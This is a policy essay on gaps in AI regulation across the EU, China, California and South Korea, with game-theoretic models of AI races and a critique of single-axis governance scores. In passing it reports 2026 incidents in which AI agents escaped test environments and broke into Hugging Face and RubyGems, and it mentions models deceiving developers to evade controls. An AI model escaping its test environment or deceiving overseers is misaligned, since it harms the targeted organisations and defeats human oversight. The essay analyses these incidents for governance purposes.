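China's 2023 measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The preamble to the EU's AI Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the same paragraph states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so a frontier developer could cite it to claim the exemption and a regulator could cite it to deny the claim.

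California goes furthest. Its law requires each large developer to include catastrophic risks from "the internal use of its frontier models" in its published framework. But developers write those frameworks themselves, and most of the incidents they must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. They may not have to report an agent that breaks into a company but hurts nobody. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has received any about these incidents.

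#### Does the AI Act reach a test in California?

The AI Act's Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition doesn't seem to fit agents that end up inside a real company, because nobody intended them to leave the test.

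Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. He thinks experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers before a developer has released a model. Constantin reports that other lawyers go further and argue that the research exemption excludes testing from the Act.

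The Commission holds that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main pre-training run. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Act's wording gives this view some support, since Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc. On that theory, the Commission would accuse a provider that sells in Europe of assessing its models' risks badly, and wouldn't have to regulate the test itself.

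The disagreement seems to depend on what triggers the duties. The text seems to best fit a reading in which selling a model in the EU triggers them, and they then cover the model's whole life. On that reading, both sides would be partly right, because a developer would be responsible for how it tested a model before releasing it but would have no duties for a model it never sold.

The reading would also treat the Anthropic incidents differently depending on which of three models was involved. Opus 4.7 is a commercial product and Mythos 5 went to selected partners, so the Commission has a plausible case on both, although it would need to know whether each test came before or after release. The third was an internal research model, which is the hardest kind for the Commission to reach and arguably the one it most needs to see.

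EU rules still apply to an American lab that sells in Europe, as a lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out. Timing may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosed incidents all happened before the Commission's powers began in August. The labs' duties took effect a year earlier, so the Commission may have to show that a failure continued after its powers began.

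Even if the Commission won the argument, its remedies would still be designed for products. It can recall a model from the EU market, but a laboratory in San Francisco could still run it. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. He suggests checking whether companies keep the commitments they made in the EU's code of practice, and clarifying which precautions regulators could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem.

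### Military and national-security use

Military and national security use is the gap that the regimes share most fully. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. South Korea's law excludes AI for defence and national security in similar terms. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government". China's 2023 measures don't cover military use even without an exemption, because an army that uses a model isn't offering a service to the public.

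EU lawmakers had little choice but to exempt military AI. Under the EU's founding treaty, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so a Brussels agency that inspected the French army's AI would face an immediate legal challenge. Governments also have practical reasons for secrecy, since a published risk report on a military cyber model could show an adversary what to defend against.

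The gap is limited because the Act's military exemption covers only AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from systems, as Marcelin (2026) of the European Parliament's research service outlines. A company that sells the same model to banks and to a defence ministry must therefore still meet the Act's duties for that model, even though the ministry's targeting software is exempt. A model built for one army alone is harder to classify, but the Commission is unlikely to pursue such a case.

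Other law, including the law of war, applies to armed forces. Many states must review whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. These reviews focus on how soldiers would use the weapon against an enemy, and would not necessarily catch a model that escapes a test environment before deployment.

Stricter national rules would not close this gap by themselves. A government could triple its fines for commercial developers without changing the rules for its own military laboratories. It might even move dangerous work into those laboratories, which its AI regulator can't inspect.

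### Models just below a threshold

The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the thresholds in California and South Korea are ten times higher. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations falls below all of them. China would check such a model's outputs if a company offered it to the Chinese public, but none of the four regimes would automatically require tests for dangerous capabilities.

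This gap grows as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach a given ability, which is roughly what Epoch AI has estimated for past language models. An ability that took 10^26 operations would then take less than 10^25 after

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If lawmakers set a threshold that covered every frontier model at the time, after about two years it would miss new models as capable as the ones they had worried about.

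Regulators have tools for this. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a particular model, and *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) mentions a criterion unrelated to computation, more than 10,000 registered business users. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

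This makes the gap less worrying than internal deployment, at least for models on sale. Somebody still has to notice the model first, though. A popular chatbot will attract attention whatever its size, but a small specialised model with a few hundred customers could go unnoticed for a long time, and its developer has no duty to notify anyone.

### Openly published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. The EU relaxes some documentation duties for these models, but "this exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". A developer that publishes a frontier model in Europe must therefore assess it like any other frontier model.

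Once a model has been released and thousands of people have copies, neither the developer nor the European Commission can restrict or withdraw it. Most people who modify it also fall outside the rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

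California's frontier duties fall on the developer that trained the model, not on someone who later adapts it at small scale. China regulates the public services that companies build on open models, but those rules don't cover a foreigner who downloads Chinese weights and runs them at home, because that person isn't offering a service to the Chinese public.

Industry disputes the need to close this gap. According to Mills, more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that restrictions on open models would concentrate AI in too few hands. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson from the attack on his company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI safety will be solved "in the open, collaboratively", with broad access to AI for defenders.

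Both make a reasonable point, since none of the 2026 incidents described here involved agents running on downloaded weights, and outside researchers can examine open models without asking permission. But hosting open models is Delangue's company's business, and his argument is about whether open release is good on balance, not who must act if a particular release turns out badly. At present nobody has an enforceable duty that would get the copies back.

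### Harm that crosses a border

The EU AI Act applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Its definition of systemic risk requires "a significant impact on the Union market". South Korea's law is broader because it applies to conduct abroad that affects the country's users or market, but its fines are very small.

An AI agent could escape from a test at a laboratory in country A and damage a hospital network in country B. If the laboratory sells nothing in B, B's AI rules may not apply to it. A's rules may apply, but its regulator would have to decide whether to punish a domestic company for harm done only to foreigners. If A's rules also exempt testing, neither regulator has a clear case.

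B has other laws. Breaking into computers is a crime almost everywhere, and the hospital could sue. But prosecutors usually have to prove intent, and no person at the laboratory intended the attack. Gori pointed out to Soares that, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. With AI, the question is whether that defence is enough or whether courts should examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control. These laws also apply only after the damage, while an AI safety rule would have required precautions in A.

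According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur. Months after that incident, the Commission asked where the EU had been affected, which suggests it didn't have a complete list.

### Reports that reach one regulator

Under the AI Act, a provider must report serious incidents "to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. South Korea's go to its science ministry. None of these laws obliges a regulator to warn its counterpart abroad. The Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have agreed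 to protect it, but it doesn't have to.

A developer that operates everywhere may report incidents to every national authority that requires it. But each law has its own definition of a reportable incident, so the same event may be reportable in one country and not in another. If a country has no such law, its government may not be told about an incident even when the victims are there.

Lawyers disagree even about the best-known case, the serious incident report that OpenAI filed with the EU over Hugging Face. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required the report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act did, but that it may not require reports of future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm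 to health or property, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An escape that someone catches early may cause none of these, although it would be a very useful warning.

For example, OpenAI made no formal report of the RubyGems incident, the Commission confirmed in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv says the rules required a report, but that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI told AFP that its systems had used RubyGems only to get internet access for "harmless tasks". The incident had come to light only recently, so OpenAI may not have known about it in May. Still, a report in May might have prompted every developer to check its test environments before the Hugging Face incident in July.

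For now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, finds a similar problem in the EU's code of practice, which names the stages at which a provider must disclose something but lets the provider decide what is relevant. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it cautiously counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was able but unwilling. If another developer counted refusals as failures, a regulator that compared the two sets of scores would be misled, and so would two regulators that each held one set and exchanged them.

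US legislators may repeat the omission. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report only a short list of severe events, and only if they occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test. The bill's draft dates from 13 July, before the incident became public, which may explain the mismatch.

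| Gap | EU | China | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Disputed | Outside the generative AI measures | Company's own framework, risk summaries | Unclear |
| Military use | Excluded | Outside the generative AI measures | Federal activity excluded | Excluded |
| Model below 10^25 operations | Safety duties only if the Commission designates it | Content rules only | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
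| Open weights after release | No workable recall | Only services offered to the Chinese public | No duty on small-scale modifiers | No workable recall |
| Harm abroad | Depends on a link to the EU market | Depends on a link to the Chinese public | Possible, if the developer falls under the state's law | Depends on an effect in Korea |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office, national authorities | Chinese authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Science ministry |

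### Why a strict government may leave a gap open

Some of these gaps are accidents of drafting, and the military gap partly reflects the limits of EU powers. But a government may also knowingly leave open a gap it could close because it fears falling behind a rival.

Suppose two blocs both regulate public AI products strictly, and each must decide whether to extend its rules to what its developers do in-house. Extending them is the cautious choice, but it slows the developers down compared with leaving the gap open.

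The bloc that reaches some decisive AI capability first wins a prize worth 10. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. If only one is fast, it wins 75 percent of the time. The probability of a catastrophe is 5 percent if both are cautious, 15 percent if one is fast and 25 percent if both are. A catastrophe costs each bloc D, whoever caused it. The expected results are:

| | The other bloc is cautious | The other bloc is fast |
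|---|---|---|
| **This bloc is cautious** | 5 − 0.05D | 2.5 − 0.15D |
| **This bloc is fast** | 7.5 − 0.15D | 5 − 0.25D |

If the other bloc is cautious, speed is better when

7.5 − 0.15D > 5 − 0.05D, which gives D < 25

If the other bloc is fast, speed is better when

5 − 0.25D > 2.5 − 0.15D, which again gives D < 25

Each bloc can decide without guessing what the other will do. Speed is the better choice if D is below 25, and caution if it is above.

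At D = 20, both blocs choose speed and each gets 5 − 5 = 0. If both chose caution, each would get 5 − 1 = 4. But a bloc that switches to caution while the other stays fast gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and if both were cautious, either could raise its result from 4 to 4.5 by speeding up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

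Each bloc speeds up because it ignores the harm that crosses the border. Speeding up raises its expected prize by 2.5, all taken from its rival, and raises the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. At D = 20, that added risk is an expected loss of 2 for each bloc. The bloc goes ahead because its gain of 2.5 exceeds its own loss of 2, even though the two blocs together lose 4 and gain nothing.

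The break-even point has a general form:

D* = prize × (increase in the chance of winning) / (increase in the chance of catastrophe) = 10 × 0.25 / 0.10 = 25

If a lone fast bloc won only 60 percent of the time, D* would fall to 10. If a government believed that speed added 2 percentage points of risk instead of 10, D* would rise to 125.

The heads of the leading laboratories seem to think they are in a similar position. Soares reports that in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. Unlike governments, companies can have other reasons to welcome a slower race. Still, these rivals all say they would prefer to slow down and none does so alone, which is what the game predicts at D = 20.

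#### Published models of AI races

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then linked to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a richer version of this game in which teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

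A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It overtakes if

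s − Δ > s(1 − e), which gives s > Δ / e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level s of at most Δ / e, its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, s is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity fell to 0.2 with the same lead, the leader could be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that having more teams makes a race more dangerous. Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can also make it more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for regulators sharing everything, because reporting an accident to a foreign government might also reveal how far ahead a developer is.

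In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can trade safety for an advantage and show that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. A state that is well behind may gamble because it has less to lose. The same is true in the two-bloc game if a catastrophe also destroys the prize. Two matched blocs would then choose speed only if D were below 16.25. A bloc that could raise its chance of winning from 10 to 35 percent by speeding up against a cautious leader would do so for any D below 20.25. Its chance of winning rises by as much as a matched bloc's would, but it risks a smaller expected prize.

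#### Governments that fear large losses

The two-bloc game also supports an objection to the whole argument. If D, the cost of a catastrophe, is above 25, caution is best for each bloc whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty. At D = 30, a bloc that speeds up alone lowers its own payoff from 3.5 to 3. A government that takes catastrophe seriously should surely put its cost at more than two and a half times the prize, and would then close the gaps in its rules out of self-interest.

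This is correct within the model, and it is a good reason not to assume that uncoordinated governments must race. But it holds only if both governments take that view. Suppose one puts D at 30 and the other at 20. The more worried government stays cautious, the other speeds up, and the more worried government's result falls from 3.5 to 2.5 − 4.5 = −2. It can't fix this by making its own rules stricter, since it is already as cautious as the model allows.

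The objection also depends on what governments believe about the risk from speed, and for years they have had little evidence about it. A government that thinks speed adds 2 percentage points of risk would race even if it put D at 100. Reports of real incidents are some of the best evidence that could change its estimate. OpenAI's agents entered RubyGems in May, but the public learned of it only in September.

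## Why one governance score misjudges this world

In the two-bloc race, the more worried government could not protect itself by tightening its own rules. A scenario author who scores AI governance on a single scale from weak to strong cannot show this, because strict but uncoordinated regimes get the same high score as equally strict regimes that share incident reports and accept each other's tests.

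### How an author builds the score

The author rates each regime for governance strength, averages the ratings and marks the result on the line. If sᵢ is the strength of regime i, between 0 and 1, and mᵢ is its weight (perhaps its share of the world market for AI), the score is

S = Σ mᵢsᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1

Suppose the EU, China and the United States each rate 0.8. The overall score is then 0.8 whatever the weights are. It stays at 0.8 even if all three regulate the same public products and ignore in-house models, or if one forbids what another requires.

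The formula has a term for each regime but none for pairs of regimes, and whether rules fit together depends on the pair. A group of n regimes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 24 countries have 276. A table with one row per country can't record how well the rules of each pair fit together.

Averages also have the better-known fault of mixing strict regimes with lax ones. Ratings of 1, 1 and 0.4 average 0.8 too, although a developer might move to the country rated 0.4. An author can deal with this by reporting the lowest rating next to the average. The comparison below avoids the problem by making all the regimes within each world equally strong.

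### Two worlds

In World A, every regime has a strength of 0.8, but none coordinates with any other. In World B, every regime has a strength of 0.6, but the governments share incident reports, accept each other's tests and have agreed on some limits on what developers do in-house. The table divides frontier risk into four parts and gives an invented figure for how much of each the rules remove.

| Source of risk | Share of all risk | Removed in World A (strict, uncoordinated) | Removed in World B (less strict, coordinated) |
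|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Internal development | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| State use | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cross-border spread | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **All frontier risk** | **1.00** | **0.41** | **0.52** |

World A's rules perform as well as their rating on public release, because that is mostly what they regulate. On the other three they run into the gaps in coverage that all the present regimes share. The totals are

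World A: 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.41

World B: 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.52

World A comes first on the strength line, by 0.8 to 0.6. But World B removes more risk.

The result depends on how much of the risk comes from public release. Call that share p, and let the other three keep their proportions. World A's rules remove 15 percent of the other risks on average, and World B's remove about 46.7 percent. World A is therefore safer when

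0.8p + 0.15(1 − p) > 0.6p + 0.467(1 − p), which gives p > 0.317 / 0.517 ≈ 61%

The strength line ranks these two worlds correctly only if public release accounts for more than about 61 percent of frontier risk. Nobody knows the real share. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all began in tests, which is some evidence that the share is lower than that, but a few break-ins are weak evidence about where the worst harms would come from.

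World B wins because the invented figures are based on the assumption that coordination works. If coordination left World B no better than World A on internal development and state use, World B would need to remove more than 52 percent of the cross-border risk to stay ahead, which is a lot to expect from an information-sharing agreement. So the example shows only that the strength score would be the same whether or not coordination worked, not that a coordinated world is safer.

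*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists three reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to domestic regulation. Checking compliance probably requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, harm from AI can cross borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. The third reason is also the argument of the two-bloc race and the main support for World B's higher figure on internal development.

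*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that shared tests and incident reports help only if they cover the actors and activities that create the hazard. An agreement that left out armies would not improve the state-use row. The paper also notes that coordination doesn't require identical rules everywhere, so the governments in World B could keep quite different laws as long as they dealt with the gaps between them.

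### Tools that work better with several governments

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to govern AI models while they are running, a stage engineers call inference. It rates how useful each would be in four settings: regulation by one country, agreement between countries, self-regulation by industry, and control by cloud providers and online marketplaces. A tool rated a "lever" is central to what the people in charge can do, and a "supporting" tool adds some protection. A tool can also be rated irrelevant or impossible to use in that setting.

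| Setting | Levers |
|---|---|
| One country regulating alone | Usage records; identity checks on customers; licences for each deployment; output filters; limits on where a model runs; limits on how fast customers can use it; an off-switch |
| Agreement between countries | Monitoring of computation that is spread across borders; proof from secure hardware of what software ran; cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions; verifiable reports of capability tests; limits on where a model runs |

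One country acting alone has seven levers and an agreement has five, but only one lever is on both lists, so countries that regulated strictly and also had an agreement would have eleven. A score that simply counted levers would rank national regulation as the stronger approach, even though an agreement provides four levers that national regulation lacks.

An international agreement mostly adds ways to verify compliance. Ansari explains that a cryptographic proof is only as useful as the authority that verifies it. A national regulator can send inspectors to a company on its own territory, but a foreign regulator needs evidence that both sides trust. Several governments can jointly set up a body to certify that evidence. They can also track computation that moves between their countries, which no single regulator can follow from end to end.

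These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked how ready the technology was for seven of the twenty tools, but not how useful each tool would be in each setting. Ansari also rates all four levers that an agreement adds as supporting for a country acting alone, so coordination makes existing tools more powerful rather than creating them. The gain might be smaller than the jump from seven levers to eleven suggests.

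Ansari also found no tool adequate against a highly capable state running its own models, which is a reason to doubt even the modest 0.2 for state use in World B. If that figure were zero, World B would still remove 0.49 of the risk, so the ranking of the two worlds wouldn't change. The paper has less bearing on internal development, since much of that is training.

### High marks that hide low ones

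Adding coordination to the score as another item would still leave a problem, because most scores let a high mark on one item make up for a low mark on another, a property called compensability.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) illustrates it with two imaginary countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different. The handbook's partial remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root:

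⁴√(21 × 1 × 1 × 1) ≈ 2.14 and ⁴√(6 × 6 × 6 × 6) = 6

Under this method, the lopsided country also gains more from improving a weak area. Raising one of its 1s to 2 increases its result by 0.40, from 2.14 to 2.54, while a one-point improvement increases the balanced country's result by 0.23.

Using the geometric mean doesn't fix the original strength score. If every regime in World A rates 0.8, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all 0.8, because no regime has a lower score. Compensability, where high scores offset low ones, becomes the problem only once the score includes coordination.

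Suppose a score has six equally weighted parts, five on national rules and one on coordination. World A gets 0.8 on five parts and 0 on the last, and World B gets 0.6 on all six. The averages are

World A: (5 × 0.8 + 0) / 6 ≈ 0.67 and World B: 0.60

World A still comes first. If w is the weight on coordination, World A scores 0.8(1 − w), which falls below 0.6 only when w is more than 25 percent. A geometric mean would overcorrect by giving World A a score of zero, the same as a world without strict rules would get if it had no rules at all.

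*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses a composite score that is the plain average of six clusters, one of which covers participation in international AI governance. Another cluster includes a scale for AI legislation that gives 10 points for a fully enforced law, 8 for partial enforcement, 6 for a law that parliament has adopted, 4 for a pending one, 2 for one that the government has only indicated and 0 for none. Two countries whose fully enforced laws contradicted each other would both get 10. Taking part in international bodies doesn't make a country's rules compatible with other countries' rules, because it can attend every summit and still have a law that matches none abroad. The composite also counts such things as population and investment, so it isn't meant as a pure measure of how strong a country's rules are.

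The OECD handbook raises a more basic objection to adding scores together. A sum is valid only if the items neither reinforce nor undermine each other, and the handbook questions whether this is ever true of the environment. In laboratory experiments, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together did much more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects.

National rules can conflict with each other. If one country required chatbot companies to keep users' conversations for 30 days and another required them to delete conversations within seven, each rule would raise its own country's governance score, but no single version of a chatbot could obey both.

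### What published indexes measure

Most rankings of AI governance were not designed to include an item on international coordination, and adding one would at least be a start. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on 38 indicators, from children's rights to cybersecurity. Government policy makes up 60 percent of the score, background conditions such as the rule of law 30 percent, and the work of civil society 10 percent.

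None of the 38 indicators measures whether a country's rules fit with those of other countries. When the researchers matched the indicators to the principles and policy areas in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, they left the entry for development and international cooperation blank. The index includes international law as one type of legal framework a country can have, but seems to treat it as one more rule in force there. This is reasonable for an index of how each country protects human rights, but it makes the index unsuitable as the governance axis of a scenario.

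Adeleke and colleagues took some steps to limit compensability. A policy framework loses a tenth of its score if it exempts defence and security. A country also loses between 4 and 10 percent of its total if the researchers have documented its government using AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, as they did for 35 countries. But even at 10 percent, a similar penalty for missing coordination would only cut World A's score from 0.8 to 0.72, still well ahead of World B's 0.6.

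The ranking is an unreliable guide to how strictly countries regulate frontier AI developers. It placed the United States 27th, South Korea 37th and China 42nd, although the US federal government has the weakest binding rules for these developers of the three. China's position also ranged from 40th to 72nd when auditors tried other reasonable ways of calculating the scores.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring coordination. The conference is an international organisation based in China, and its report assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators. One indicator covers mutual recognition of certificates and cross-border enforcement, and another covers risk warnings between countries and joint exercises. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had stable arrangements for either one, while 14 of the 24 had them for taking part in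 international mechanisms and sharing standards.

The report doesn't combine its indicators into a single score for each country, so a high mark on one can't hide a low mark on another. But it rates countries one at a time, so two countries could both do well on mutual recognition because of deals with other partners while rejecting each other's certificates. The report also credits EU law to France, Germany and Italy separately, which counts a single regime three times in its percentages. It leaves out military uses.

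A scenario author could rate only the pairs among a few regimes, since rating all 276 pairs of countries would be tedious. The EU, China, the United States and South Korea, for example, form only six pairs. For each pair, the author could note whether either side accepts the other's tests, whether they exchange incident reports and whether any of their rules conflict.

### When the weakest country decides

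The right way to combine countries' efforts depends on the risk. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied this question for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually assumed that the total was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer added the weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest contribution counts, and the best-shot rule, under which only the largest counts.

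AI governance has examples of all three. If each country shuts down the AI scams that target its own citizens, the total benefit is roughly the sum of their efforts. If four countries forbid the publication of a dangerous model's weights and a fifth allows it, people everywhere can download the model, so the fifth country decides the outcome. And if one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop agents from escaping their test environments, everyone can copy it.

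Many risks fall somewhere between the sum and the weakest link. In a later correction to the paper, Hirshleifer handled these cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and weighting them:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on x₁ gives the weakest link. Suppose one country has a strength of 0.4 and the other four have 0.9. The average is 0.8 and the weakest link is 0.4. If the weights fall steadily from 5/15 for the weakest country to 1/15 for the strongest, the result is about 0.73.

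This is a better way to average strict countries with lax ones, but it makes no difference in World A, where all the countries are equally strict and the weak links are state use and cross-border spread. Adding up the four sources of risk, as the table does, makes sense for accidents because nobody plans them. But someone who wants to misuse a frontier model can look for the least protected route, so protection against them is closer to the lowest figure in the column, which is 0 in World A and 0.2 in World B.

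Hirshleifer also found that people underprovide weakest-link goods much less than ordinary ones. Suppose a unit of effort costs a country 2, and each of two countries gains 3 from the first unit of protection and 1.5 from the second. If efforts add up and one country has already provided a unit, the other would gain only 1.5 by adding another, so it does nothing, even though the two countries together would gain 3. Under the weakest-link rule, neither has any protection until both act, so matching the other's effort brings a gain of 3 for a cost of 2, and each country contributes if it expects the other to. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

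Some coordination failures are harder to fix than others. Where the weakest link determines the outcome, governments may mainly need reassurance that the others will do their part. Reassurance would not be enough in the two-bloc race at D = 20, where each bloc gains by moving fast whatever the other does.

### How climate modellers keep the two apart

Climate policy has had the same problem for longer, because carbon prices can differ both in how high they are and in how uniform they are across countries. In the scenario framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relies on, modellers choose a target for the end of the century and separately choose how soon each region joins a common policy. In some runs, the whole world has one carbon price almost from the start, while in others, poorer regions join decades after richer ones.

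Modellers can hold a climate target fixed and see how much fragmentation adds to the cost of meeting it, or whether it can still be met. In the storyline with the most rivalry between regions, no model could meet a target consistent with keeping warming to about 2°C. That storyline also assumes slow economic growth and fast population growth, so fragmentation isn't the only reason for the failure.

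Climate researchers also measure a harm from uneven rules called carbon leakage, in which emissions move to places with weaker rules. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 10 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 10 percent and global emissions fall by 90 tonnes.

*Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (2021) predicts that widely differing prices will push electricity generation from one region to another. But the earlier studies it reviews found less cause for concern. Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system caused leakage from European manufacturing. Another study, of policies in Europe, China and the United States, concluded that leakage was not a strong argument against ambitious countries moving early. This may be partly because governments tried to prevent leakage, for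 example by giving exposed industries free permits.

These findings suggest that strict rules keep most of their effect when other countries' rules are looser. Arbitrage against AI rules has also been modest so far. If fragmentation weakened rules only through leakage, World A's strength would fall to 0.8(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the leakage rate. World A would then stay ahead of World B until a quarter of the regulated activity had moved elsewhere, which is far more than moved in European manufacturing.

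World A does badly in the table mainly because most of its remaining risk comes from activity that the strict rules never reached, rather than from leakage. Climate policy has less trouble of this kind because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and everyone can count it in the same unit. Regulators have no such unit for testing whether a model could help build a weapon.

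### When one line is enough

The OECD accepts that people find a composite index much easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, though it also warns that they often misinterpret it. Each extra axis with two extremes also doubles the number of possible worlds. Four axes give 16 and five give 32, which is too many for most readers.

Scenario writers can limit the number of scenarios without merging axes. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, began with nine yes-or-no parameters, which have 512 combinations. The team then ruled out pairs and triplets of parameter values that made no sense or mattered little for policy, and aimed for about ten groups of combinations. A tenth parameter would double the combinations but not necessarily the number of scenarios.

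One of those nine parameters is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding safety agreement. None measures the strength of national rules. A world with strict but separate regimes therefore gets the same "no" as a world with hardly any rules. This is the opposite of the mistake on the strength line. Another parameter, whether safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, may reflect some of the difference.

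The best argument for a single axis is that countries with stronger national rules may also coordinate more internationally. The World Internet Conference found that richer countries were better prepared overall, and a government that can afford a good testing institute can also afford to send its staff abroad. If strength and coordination nearly always go together, a second axis adds little and counts the same thing twice.

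The OECD handbook advises against settling this by correlation alone. In one index of companies' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but it still wasn't clear that they measured the same thing. A correlation across countries today is also weak evidence about possible futures, since scenarios exist partly to explore what happens if things that usually occur together no longer do.

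The strength line can rank two worlds in the wrong order only if the stricter one is also less coordinated. It works well enough for scenarios that range from weak, separate rules to strong, shared ones. It also works where national rules are so weak that there is little to coordinate, or where the risk stays inside one country, as with biased software for screening job applications. A planner who takes foreign policy as given can also use it, holding coordination fixed and varying only the strength of the rules at home.

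### Questions to ask before merging the two

An author who is tempted to put national strength and international coordination on one axis could start with these questions:

1. Does any plausible scenario in the set combine strict rules with little coordination? If not, is that because such a world is unlikely or because the axis has no place for it?
2. How much of the risk under study would national rules reach if every country enforced them well? In the two-world example, the answer had to be above about 61 percent for the strength line to work.
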